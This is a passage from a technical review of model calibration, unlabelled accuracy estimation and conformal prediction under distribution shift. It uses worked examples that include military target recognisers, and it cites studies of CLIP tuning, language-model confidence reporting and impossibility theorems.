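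None of the repairs they tried was enough. Temperature scaling moved the 0.40 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat at the third grade but worsened calibration for one encoder at the fifth. The members of each ensemble shared the same encoder and differed only in the classifier on top, so these ensembles were closer to the final-layer methods of 2019 than to the full ensembles that did so well then. A Bayesian classifier roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

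Picking the encoder with the best calibration on clear images would have done little to avoid the problem, because the ranking of the 16 encoders by ECE on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking at the third grade of cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Withholding the least confident tenth of answers raised the accuracy of the rest on clear images, but this gain shrank towards zero as the corruption increased.

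Surprisingly, pretraining on the right kind of image was associated with worse calibration. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' output changed less when an image deteriorated, and they hypothesise that the classifier's confidence therefore fell too little. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, was an exception. The satellite and photograph encoders also differ in design and size, and photograph models are often trained on deliberately blurred or recoloured pictures. The study kept every encoder fixed, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, so full retraining might give better results. Together, the three studies support the use of foundation models, but a developer can't assume that a particular one will stay calibrated under a particular shift.

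### Adapting a model to new data

Users often adapt a general model to their own task, and this can change its calibration. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the wording around the class name with numbers learned from a few labelled images. The tuned model can still classify kinds of objects that were not in those images, because it needs only the name of each class.

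*M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) measured how tuning affects confidence across ten image collections. After tuning with CoOp, an early method, the model was underconfident on the classes used for tuning, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.8 per cent. It was overconfident on new classes, where ECE rose from about 4.5 to 12.6 per cent and accuracy fell from about 75 to 69 per cent.

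Their remedy keeps the tuned text representations close to the original ones and pushes different classes apart. It lowered the ECE on new classes to 4.75 per cent, about where it was before tuning. Several newer tuning methods had much less of this problem even without the remedy. When Ahamed and colleagues tested one of these, MaPLe, on shifted versions of ImageNet, the tuned model was more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the untuned one. So tuning doesn't always damage calibration, and the kind of shift seems to matter.

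Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use with only unlabelled inputs, improves accuracy under shift but can worsen calibration. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), Jiang, Sun and colleagues applied five such methods to CLIP on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Average accuracy rose from 57.2 per cent to between 58.5 and 64.1 per cent, depending on the method, but average expected calibration error also rose, from 5.0 per cent to between 10.9 and 28.5 per cent.

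Much of the extra confidence came without any improvement in the answers. On ImageNet-A, four of the methods left the model's answer unchanged for 61 to 90 per cent of the images. Accuracy on those images therefore stayed the same, yet average confidence on them rose by 9 to 30 percentage points. The adaptation used no labels, so it could not take into account whether these answers were right.

Jiang and colleagues propose a correction that raises the temperature for an image whenever adaptation makes its probabilities more concentrated, until they are as spread out as before. It needs no labels, keeps the gain in accuracy and lowers average ECE to between 5.6 and 8.2 per cent. But it assumes that the original confidence was about right. On a collection where CLIP had been underconfident, one adaptation method had reduced the ECE from 5.1 to 1.7 per cent, and the correction raised it to 5.4.

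### The stated confidence of language models

A language model can give its confidence as part of its reply, and developers can train it to do this well. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state one probability of success before reasoning about a question and another after answering it. The reward depends on how close the first number is to the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and how close the second is to 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. All the training questions were mathematical problems with numerical answers.

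They then tested the models on other subjects, using the second number as the confidence. For the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Test | Accuracy with CALIBER | ECE after training for correct answers only | ECE with CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.82 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 0.58 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
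| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.57 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions | 0.05 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

The improvement is large in every row. The model was about as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, which shows that calibration learned in one subject can carry over to another, although GPQA has only 198 questions. The calibration did not carry over to SimpleQA. With 5 per cent of answers right, an ECE of 0.399 means that the model's average stated confidence was between 35 and 45 per cent. A user could not have predicted from the first three rows that the fourth would be so much worse.

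Collecting correct answers for each new subject is expensive, so some researchers try to do without them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), by Zollo, Wang and Zemel, uses a model's agreement with itself instead. They ask the model each question twice and record whether the two answers match. From many pairs of answers, they learn to convert a confidence score into the probability that the model would repeat its answer. They prove that the error in this probability shrinks as the number of questions grows, provided the questions come from the same source as those the model will be used on.

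Zollo and colleagues show that, at any stated confidence, the calibration error for correctness is at most the error for self-agreement (how often the model repeats the same answer) plus the average difference between self-agreement and correctness. Their guarantee covers only the first term, so it does not extend to correctness. In their experiments with nine models and five tasks, the second term was small enough for calibration to improve substantially. But a model that gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten has a self-agreement of 0.9 and an accuracy of zero, and this cannot be detected from the unlabelled questions.

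### What an average can hide

Even a perfect ECE is little evidence about any particular answer. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can achieve one by ignoring its input and always giving each class its overall frequency as a probability. Something close to this happened in experiments by Finlay and colleagues, where one of the rival training methods gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost as good as CALIBER's. In comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence only 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The model was right on 83 per cent of the questions and apparently reported roughly that figure for nearly all of them. Raising the acceptance threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would therefore have switched from accepting almost all its answers to rejecting almost all of them.

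A model can also be calibrated overall and badly wrong in one place. Suppose a target recogniser gives 1,000 answers, all with confidence 0.9:

| Place | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 800 | 780 | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| Towns | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The ECE is zero. A weapon with a firing threshold of 0.9 would approve all 1,000 targets, and 100 of them would be wrong, as its designer expected. But 80 of the 100 mistakes would be in towns, where 40 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong.

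Now suppose the fighting moves into the towns, a pure covariate shift. The recogniser is the same, but its ECE rises from zero to 0.30 because the proportions of the mixture have changed. Temperature scaling on the original mixture would not have prevented this, because the ECE there was already zero.

Calibration errors in opposite directions can also cancel. CoOp made CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.8 per cent, and overconfident on new classes, with an ECE of 12.6 per cent. If a test combined equal numbers of images from both groups, and the errors fell into the same confidence bins, the combined ECE could be as low as 2.9 per cent.

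Developers can look for such problems by measuring calibration separately for each group, if they know which groups to check and have labels for each. But the number of groups grows quickly as conditions are combined. Ten kinds of terrain, ten kinds of weather and ten viewing angles make 1,000 combinations, so even 100 labelled images of each would total 100,000. An average within one combination could still hide differences in calibration between, say, new vehicles and burnt-out ones.

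## Why accuracy cannot be read off unlabelled data

Researchers needed labels to measure the calibration errors above, and a system in use has none for its new inputs. The system can still work out its accuracy from old labelled data and the new inputs under some assumptions about how the data have changed, but the same data can't show that those assumptions are true.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

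The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap while the distribution of pictures stays the same. The accuracy of a classifier that was right 90 per cent of the time would fall to 10 per cent. The distribution of its answers and confidences would not change, nor would anything else a program could compute from the pictures alone.

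Suppose a system's accuracy is a₁ in one world and a₂ in another, and its inputs look the same in both. The system has to give the same estimate of its accuracy in both worlds, so the estimate is off by at least |a₁ − a₂| / 2 in one of them. If the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 in either world. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because they would also look the same in both worlds. A bigger network, an ensemble or a second program that checks the first doesn't help either if it works from the same inputs.

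A military example needs no magic. Suppose a recogniser registers only whether a vehicle shows signature A, say a long outline. In training, half the vehicles were military, and A appeared for 80 per cent of the military ones and 20 per cent of the civilian ones. The recogniser therefore answers "military" when it finds A and "civilian" when it doesn't, with a confidence of 0.8 in both cases, and on the training data it is perfectly calibrated. In the field, A falls from 50 to 26 per cent of inputs. Here are three possible reasons:

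- A weak bridge keeps long vehicles of both kinds off the road. Among the long vehicles that remain, the military share is the same as before, so this is a covariate shift.
- Most of the military vehicles have left. Each kind looks the same as before, so this is a label shift. If π is the new military share, then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26, which gives π = 0.1.
- Half the vehicles are still military, but many crews have hidden the outline of theirs under netting. This is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift.

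| Of 1,000 vehicles in the field | Weak bridge | Military departure | Netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military, with A | 208 | 80 | 160 |
| Civilian, with A | 52 | 180 | 100 |
| Military, without A | 148 | 20 | 340 |
| Civilian, without A | 592 | 720 | 400 |
| "Military" answers that are right | 80% | 31% | 62% |
| All answers that are right | 80% | 80% | 56% |

The recogniser receives 260 inputs with A and 740 without in every column. A weapon with a firing threshold of 0.75 would approve the same 260 vehicles each time, of which 52, 180 or 100 would be civilian. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because it is 80 per cent under both the covariate shift and the label shift, even though the "military" answers, which are the ones that matter for firing, are far less reliable under the label shift.

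New inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. If A had fallen to 10 per cent of inputs, label shift alone could not explain it, because at least 20 per cent of each kind of vehicle would still show A. But at 26 per cent both assumptions fit, and no number of further inputs would be enough to tell which one holds.

### The theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved similar limits on learning in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner gets labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new, and has to produce a classifier for the new. In one construction, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The old distribution contains only odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the new one contains only even-numbered points. The even points all have label 1 in one possible world and label 0 in another, but the learner receives the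 same data in both. Each answer its classifier gives for an even point is right in exactly one of the two worlds, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1 and at least one of them is a half or more.

Both worlds satisfy the covariate shift assumption because no point occurs in both the old and the new data, so no point changes its label. Two photographs are also hardly ever identical pixel for pixel, so for images the assumption guarantees very little unless one also assumes something about how similar inputs relate to each other.

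A bound from earlier work, which Ben-David and colleagues quote, shows what would be enough:

new error ≤ old error + d + λ

Here d measures how different the old and new inputs look to classifiers of the kind in use. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier of that kind can reach. When cats and dogs swap names, d is 0 but λ is 1, because every classifier's two error rates add up to 1. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a small d and a small λ are both necessary, and that assuming covariate shift can't replace either. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but not λ, because it depends on the new labels.

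In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which unlabelled data provably help. But even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating the accuracy of an existing classifier is, in general, as hard as learning a new one. The proof assumes that a developer knows the old distribution of inputs and labels, p_old(x, y), and the new distribution of inputs, p_new(x), perfectly, as if from unlimited data. Accuracy on the new data is identifiable if only one value is consistent with this knowledge and any assumptions about the shift. Proposition 1 states that, if the classifier may be any classifier,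 its accuracy is identifiable if and only if the same knowledge and assumptions leave only one possible p_new(y | x).

One direction of the proof is easy, because if p_new(y | x) is fixed, the developer can find the classifier's accuracy by averaging its error rate over the new inputs. For the other direction, suppose that the classes are 0 and 1 and that two candidates for p_new(y | x) remain. A classifier could answer 0 wherever class 1 is more probable under the first candidate than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less probable. This classifier makes more errors under the first candidate than under the second, so what the developer knows is consistent with two different accuracies.

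It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). A method that gives the right answer under covariate shift must give a wrong one for some classifiers under label shift.

The proposition allows the estimate to be right for some classifiers, because a particular classifier may happen to have the same accuracy in all the worlds that remain possible. The vehicle recogniser, for example, has the same accuracy in the first two columns of the table. Garg and colleagues miss this in their illustration, where the inputs of each class follow a bell curve. They state that covariate shift and label shift give different error rates for every classifier, but their derivation contains a sign error. If two classes were equally common in training, a classifier that treats them symmetrically has the same error rate under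 both shifts. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier whose error rate differs between the two shifts.

### Importance weighting

If the developer knows the type of shift, they can use old labels to estimate accuracy correctly on new data. Importance weighting counts each labelled example from the old test set more heavily if its class or similar inputs have become more common, and less heavily if they have become rarer.

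Under covariate shift the weight is p_new(x) / p_old(x), which is 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52 for a vehicle with A and 1.48 for one without. In an old test set of 1,000 vehicles, 400 military and 100 civilian vehicles have A, and weighting changes these counts to 208 and 52, as in the first column. Under label shift the weight is p_new(y) / p_old(y), which is 0.2 for military vehicles and 1.8 for civilian ones. The same 400 and 100 then become 80 and 180, as in the second column, and neither set of weights gives the counts in the third column.

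Nobody knows p(x) for real images, so engineers must estimate the ratio. The usual method, described in Dive into Deep Learning, is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its output into a weight. This fails for new inputs that could never have occurred in the old data, because their correct weight would be infinite. For label shift, engineers measure how often the original classifier confuses each pair of classes on old data, then solve for the class frequencies that would produce its predictions on new data, much as in the equation for π above. This method requires a reasonably accurate classifier and no new classes.

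Correcting for a shift under the wrong assumption can be worse than not correcting at all. In another construction by Ben-David and colleagues, with numbers added here, inputs lie between 0 and 1 and all the new ones lie above 0.9. In the old data the label is 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. The classifier must answer 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, so the classifier answers 0 for every new input. Training with importance weights moves it to 1, so the classifier answers 1 for every new input. Weighting therefore raises accuracy on the new inputs from zero to 100 per cent if the old labels still hold above 0.9, but lowers it from 100 per cent to zero if they have flipped, and the learner's data are the same in both cases.

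Knowing what causes what can help in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming label shift where the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift where the input causes the label. A vehicle's type largely determines how it looks, which favours label shift if only the mix of vehicles has changed, but not if the season, the sensor or the camouflage has changed too. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that the labels and a few input features may shift together, and accuracy is still identifiable under that assumption. But this is also an assumption about the shift, and *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes types of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

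### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy without specifying a type of shift. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled images from the old source. ATC finds the confidence threshold that exactly 100 of these images fall below, say 0.7. If 350 of 1,000 new images fall below 0.7, ATC estimates the error rate at 35 per cent. The estimate is good if the new data contain about as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. These numbers are equal on the old data because ATC sets the threshold to match the error rate there.

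ATC can use scores other than the highest confidence, and a measure of how concentrated all the probabilities are usually worked best. The next table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for that version of ATC and for the simpler method of using the network's average confidence as the estimate. Both methods used temperature scaling on old data.

| Change in the data | Average confidence | ATC |
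|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruption | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images of land use | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, same subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, same subtypes | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last four rows use broad classes made from ImageNet categories. "New subtypes" means that the test images show subtypes of these classes that were missing from training, such as a new model of launcher for a system trained to recognise launchers. ATC still did better than every other method in these rows, but an average gap of 18 points is too large for most decisions that depend on accuracy.

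Garg and colleagues explain part of the pattern with a model that has two features, one that always indicates the right class and one that is only correlated with it. Given enough data, ATC's estimate is exactly right when only the second feature's reliability changes, but it is too high when the first feature's range shrinks. They present this failure as an instance of their theorem that any method must fail under some shifts.

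### Newer methods and what they assume

Later methods improve on ATC in particular settings, usually by making a narrower assumption. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the network's probabilities on new inputs with the class frequencies in the old data. Its error estimate is half the smallest total change needed to turn the predicted probabilities into definite labels in the old proportions. On artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the estimate was off by 1.8 percentage points on average, compared with 4.6 for ATC. The method assumes that the class frequencies haven't changed. If military vehicles fell from 50 to 10 per cent of traffic and a recogniser identified every vehicle correctly with full confidence, the method would estimate its error rate at 40 per cent.

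*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen margin. A small model, trained on labelled old data, predicts whether each of the classifier's answers is right from 12 signals, such as its highest confidence. A statistical test then compares the average prediction on new and old data, and the filter returns "inconclusive" if it can't exclude a drop larger than the margin. On satellite images, with the margin set to zero, the filter never passed a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. Accuracy fell by that much in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, but this is less evidence than it sounds, because the experiments combine just 46 samples of user data with three trained models and different splits of the old data.

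Their guarantee against wrong approvals requires knowing the error in predicted correctness on the new data, and measuring that error requires labels. They therefore suggest that developers periodically collect a small labelled sample from users. They also assume that the shift is a covariate shift and that users supply representative data in good faith, and they exclude safety-critical uses that need good performance in each individual case.

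Some monitors measure disagreement instead. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that samples many variants of a network's final layer and records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the network. The monitor raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rate on familiar data. The paper proves that, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, the monitor catches harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones. Like other final-layer methods, it would miss a lorry if the input that layer receives resembles the input for a launcher.

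The two-worlds problem also turns up in ordinary business data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, study a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, which makes them likelier to cancel, or because a database fault replaces real activity with zeros, which doesn't. They tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines how many cancellations it finds with how many of its warnings are right. These were the average errors:

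| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records wrongly showed zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport here pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old label, so it assumes that only the recording has changed. Each method worked well when its own assumption held, but did worse than assuming no change when the other cause, or both causes, were present.

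Leest and colleagues propose using evidence beyond the inputs. Logs often show whether a database operation failed, so engineers can reproduce the fault on old labelled data and then apply importance weights based on features the fault didn't affect. In tests with missing values in 12 public datasets, this method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. However, the researchers introduced these faults themselves and gave the method a correct list of them. In a 12-week simulation, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons the logs didn't cover. A weapon could similarly log its own viewing angle, which might have helped with the missile in the Air Force test, but it has no log of what the other side has done to its vehicles.

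Later methods still need assumptions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) again assumes covariate shift, and *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) states that performance can be estimated without labels only under additional constraints. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.85, compared with about 0.14 for rival methods, but in tests where only a few input features shifted.

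### Worst cases and ordinary shifts

These theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. Dive into Deep Learning says that such extreme shifts are rare and that tasks usually change slowly. Without using the new labels, ATC estimated accuracy to within 5 points, on average, on most of the collections that Garg and colleagues tried. If natural shifts mostly resemble the shifts in those collections, an estimate from unlabelled data is much better than none, and an operator would be mistaken to ignore it because of a theorem.

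But researchers learned that ATC did well by checking its estimates against labels for the new data. Applying that record to the next shift assumes that it will resemble the earlier ones, which unlabelled inputs can't confirm. Ordinary changes can also cause failures. A failed database operation misled importance weighting, and new subtypes of familiar objects put ATC's estimate off by 18 points. A target recogniser will regularly encounter new subtypes, since armies keep buying and modifying vehicles.

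The record of natural shifts is also less relevant where somebody chooses the shift to fool the classifier. An army that learns which features a recogniser relies on has good reason to hide them, as in the third column of the vehicle table, or to put them on decoys. Pouget and colleagues say that deliberate manipulation could defeat their filter.

Even a few new labels help, because they give direct evidence about p_new(y | x). *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines one labelled example with 15 unlabelled ones at each time step. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that sets of candidate answers also need a labelled audit if the shift is unrestricted. In the vehicle example, inspecting 50 of the vehicles that show A would almost certainly distinguish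 the bridge from the departure, since about 40 would be military in one case and about 15 in the other. Somebody would have to inspect them before the weapon fired, without relying on the recogniser.

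## Conformal prediction and its reliance on exchangeability

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of candidate classes, such as "launcher or lorry", and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one, a frequency called coverage. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method in the early 2000s. Its guarantee has been proven for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, so it is much closer to a certificate than a confidence score is. But the proof assumes that old and new data are exchangeable, and distribution shift violates that assumption.

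### The algorithm

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets some labelled data aside for calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give it in four steps, which for a classifier look like this:

1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled data and keep the other part, with n examples, for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a score that is high when its true label fits the classifier's output badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.
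3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, score every class and return all the classes whose score is at most the threshold.

Suppose a developer has 99 calibration images and wants 90 per cent coverage. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.80, each set will contain every class to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.20. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for launcher, 0.30 for lorry and 0.15 for bus gets the set "launcher or lorry". A worse classifier gives true classes lower probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

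### The proof

The 99 calibration scores and the new image's score for its true class, which nobody knows yet, make 100 scores. We assume that no two are equal.

- The set contains the true class if the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100.
- If the 100 examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
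- The probability that the set contains the true class is therefore 90/100.

Examples are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled pack, although the cards aren't independent of each other. Conformal prediction uses this assumption only to conclude that the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, which puts its rank above 90 a tenth of the time. If the new image comes from a different source, its score may tend to be higher than the others, and its rank will then be above 90 more often than that.

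The calibration images must also be separate from the training images. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so their scores would be too low to be exchangeable with the score of a new image.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90 per cent coverage is an average over possible calibration samples. If the data are independent draws from one source, coverage with 99 calibration examples has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across samples and falls below 85 per cent for about one sample in 17. More calibration data reduce this variation.

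The 90 per cent is also an average over new cases. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range, with 95 per cent coverage, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95 per cent coverage, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

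A weapon that fired only when its prediction set contained a single class would have a similar problem. Suppose that, for 1,000 vehicles, it produces 700 two-class sets, all containing the correct class, and 300 single-class sets, of which 200 are correct. Coverage is 90 per cent, as guaranteed, but the weapon would misidentify a third of the vehicles it fired at.

Having 95 per cent coverage for each individual input would be better, but Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate the result as showing that such a method would have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every input if inputs vary continuously. The calibration data almost never contain the exact input, and the correct answers might behave differently at that one point. A method that must work for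 every possible distribution therefore has to allow for any answer there.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee: 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude solution is to aim for 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Then 0.5 per cent of patients get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to one such group, they make up at most 5 per cent of it. The ranges would be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. Guarantees become more practical if the developer names the groups in advance. In Mondrian conformal prediction, for example, each group has its own calibration data and its own threshold.

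### Coverage under shift

All these results assume exchangeable data. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), the same four researchers tested what happens when that assumption fails. They used two and a half years of records to predict electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target of 90 per cent coverage. Coverage averaged 85 per cent and was far below the target for a long stretch in the middle, when the transfers were harder to predict. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage returned to 90 per cent. They also used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote elsewhere, with only 74 per cent coverage.

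Coverage can be much worse for image classifiers. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, calibrated prediction sets on normal ImageNet photographs, again for 90 per cent coverage, and tested them on artificially corrupted ones. Coverage was 79 per cent at the lightest of five grades of corruption, 59 per cent at the third and 30 per cent at the heaviest. The sets' average size rose only from 2.7 classes to 3.3 as the classifier became less reliable. At the heaviest grade, 90 per cent coverage would have required sets of about 339 of the 1,000 classes.

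### Total variation distance

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, and it limits how much coverage a shift can destroy. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions P and Q give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

Suppose the calibration examples come from P and the new example from Q. For any given threshold, "the true class scores no more than the threshold" is an event, so its probability under Q is at most d(P, Q) lower than under P. Averaging over calibration samples gives

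coverage on new data ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

With a target of 90 per cent and a distance of 0.3, the guarantee weakens to 60 per cent. Actual coverage may be higher. If 30 of every 100 vehicles are a new model whose correct label the sets always omit, and the other 70 are like the old ones, the distance is 0.3 and coverage is 0.7 × 90, or 63 per cent. Some shifts raise coverage, such as those that bring easier cases. Barber and colleagues point out that nobody can know the direction in advance without further assumptions.

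Small distances matter more when the target miss rate is low. If a developer wants at most one miss in 1,000 and the distance is 0.01, the guarantee allows up to 11 misses in 1,000.

Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound for data in which every example may come from a different distribution:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ d(R, Rⁱ)

R is the list of all the scores, including the new one, and Rⁱ is the list after the new example is swapped with calibration example i. In the ordinary method, every weight wᵢ equals 1/(n + 1). If the data are exchangeable, swapping examples does not change the distribution, so every distance is zero and the original guarantee holds. For a single abrupt shift, this bound is weaker than the simple one. With independent data and a distance of 0.3 between old and new examples, the distance between R and Rⁱ could be as large as 0.51. The general bound is more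 useful for gradual drift, because a developer can give more weight to recent examples.

Both bounds can use the distributions of the scores instead of those of the raw data. This often makes the distance much smaller, since many changes in an image don't affect the classifier's scores.

A system can't measure the relevant distance from unlabelled inputs, because that distance also depends on the labels. In the earlier vehicle example, signature A fell from 50 to 26 per cent of inputs, a distance of 0.24 that the system can estimate. The distance between the old and new distributions of input-label pairs is also 0.24 if a weak bridge is keeping long vehicles away, but it is 0.40 if most of the military vehicles have left. It would be 0.80 if every vehicle with A were now civilian and every vehicle without it military. A coverage guarantee needs an upper limit on this distance, but the inputs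 give only a lower limit.

Barber and colleagues accept that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage on new data that do not resemble the old data at all. They leave open whether a method could determine from the data whether coverage is likely to hold.

### Weights

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee for covariate shift by giving each calibration score its importance weight, p_new(x) / p_old(x). The method also assigns the new input's weight to an infinite score. The threshold is then the smallest score at or below which at least 90 per cent of the total weight lies. If the new input's weight is more than a ninth of the calibration examples' total, over 10 per cent of all the weight lies at infinity, so the set contains every class, which is sensible for an input that was very rare in the old data.

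Weighting makes the calibration sample less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage then varies more than it would with the same number of unweighted examples. A common estimate of the equivalent number of unweighted examples is (Σw)² / Σw². If 90 of 99 examples have a weight of 0.1 and the other nine have a weight of 10, the estimate is about 11.

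The guarantee requires both a genuine covariate shift and the true ratio, and the second requirement is the larger difficulty. Correia and Louizos found that using estimated ratios raised coverage under the heaviest corruption only from 30 to 48 per cent.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends conformal guarantees well beyond covariate shift, but to use them a developer has to specify the joint distribution of old and new data. The paper also notes that standard covariate shift requires a new distribution that does not depend on the particular training data. An enemy who studied a recogniser and then changed its vehicles in response would violate that condition.

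For label shift, developers often estimate the weights from pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions on new data, treated as correct. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) predicted molecular properties this way in *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*. Every method they compared lost some coverage under stronger shift, which they attribute to the pseudo-labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use pseudo-labels for the calibration itself. They prove a minimum coverage when the change in each class's appearance is bounded. In their image tests, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. A model that mistakes camouflaged launchers for lorries would produce wrong pseudo-labels for the vehicles that matter most.

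Barber and colleagues use weights that the developer fixes in advance, without estimating a ratio. On the electricity data, they made each record count 1 per cent less than the one after it, and coverage rose from 85 to 89 per cent. For the election, they gave more weight to counties whose populations had been similar in 2016, which raised coverage from 74 to 82 per cent. The developer needs labelled examples that resemble the new case and some idea of which ones they are. With the 1 per cent weights, coverage can be up to 37 points lower when 100 labelled examples have arrived since an abrupt change, and up to 5 points lower after 300.

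### Sets that allow for a bounded shift

If the developer can bound the size of the shift, they can enlarge the sets in advance. Barber and colleagues mention a method by Cauchois and colleagues that assumes the new distribution lies within a stated f-divergence of the old one. The f-divergences, which include total variation distance, measure how much two distributions differ.

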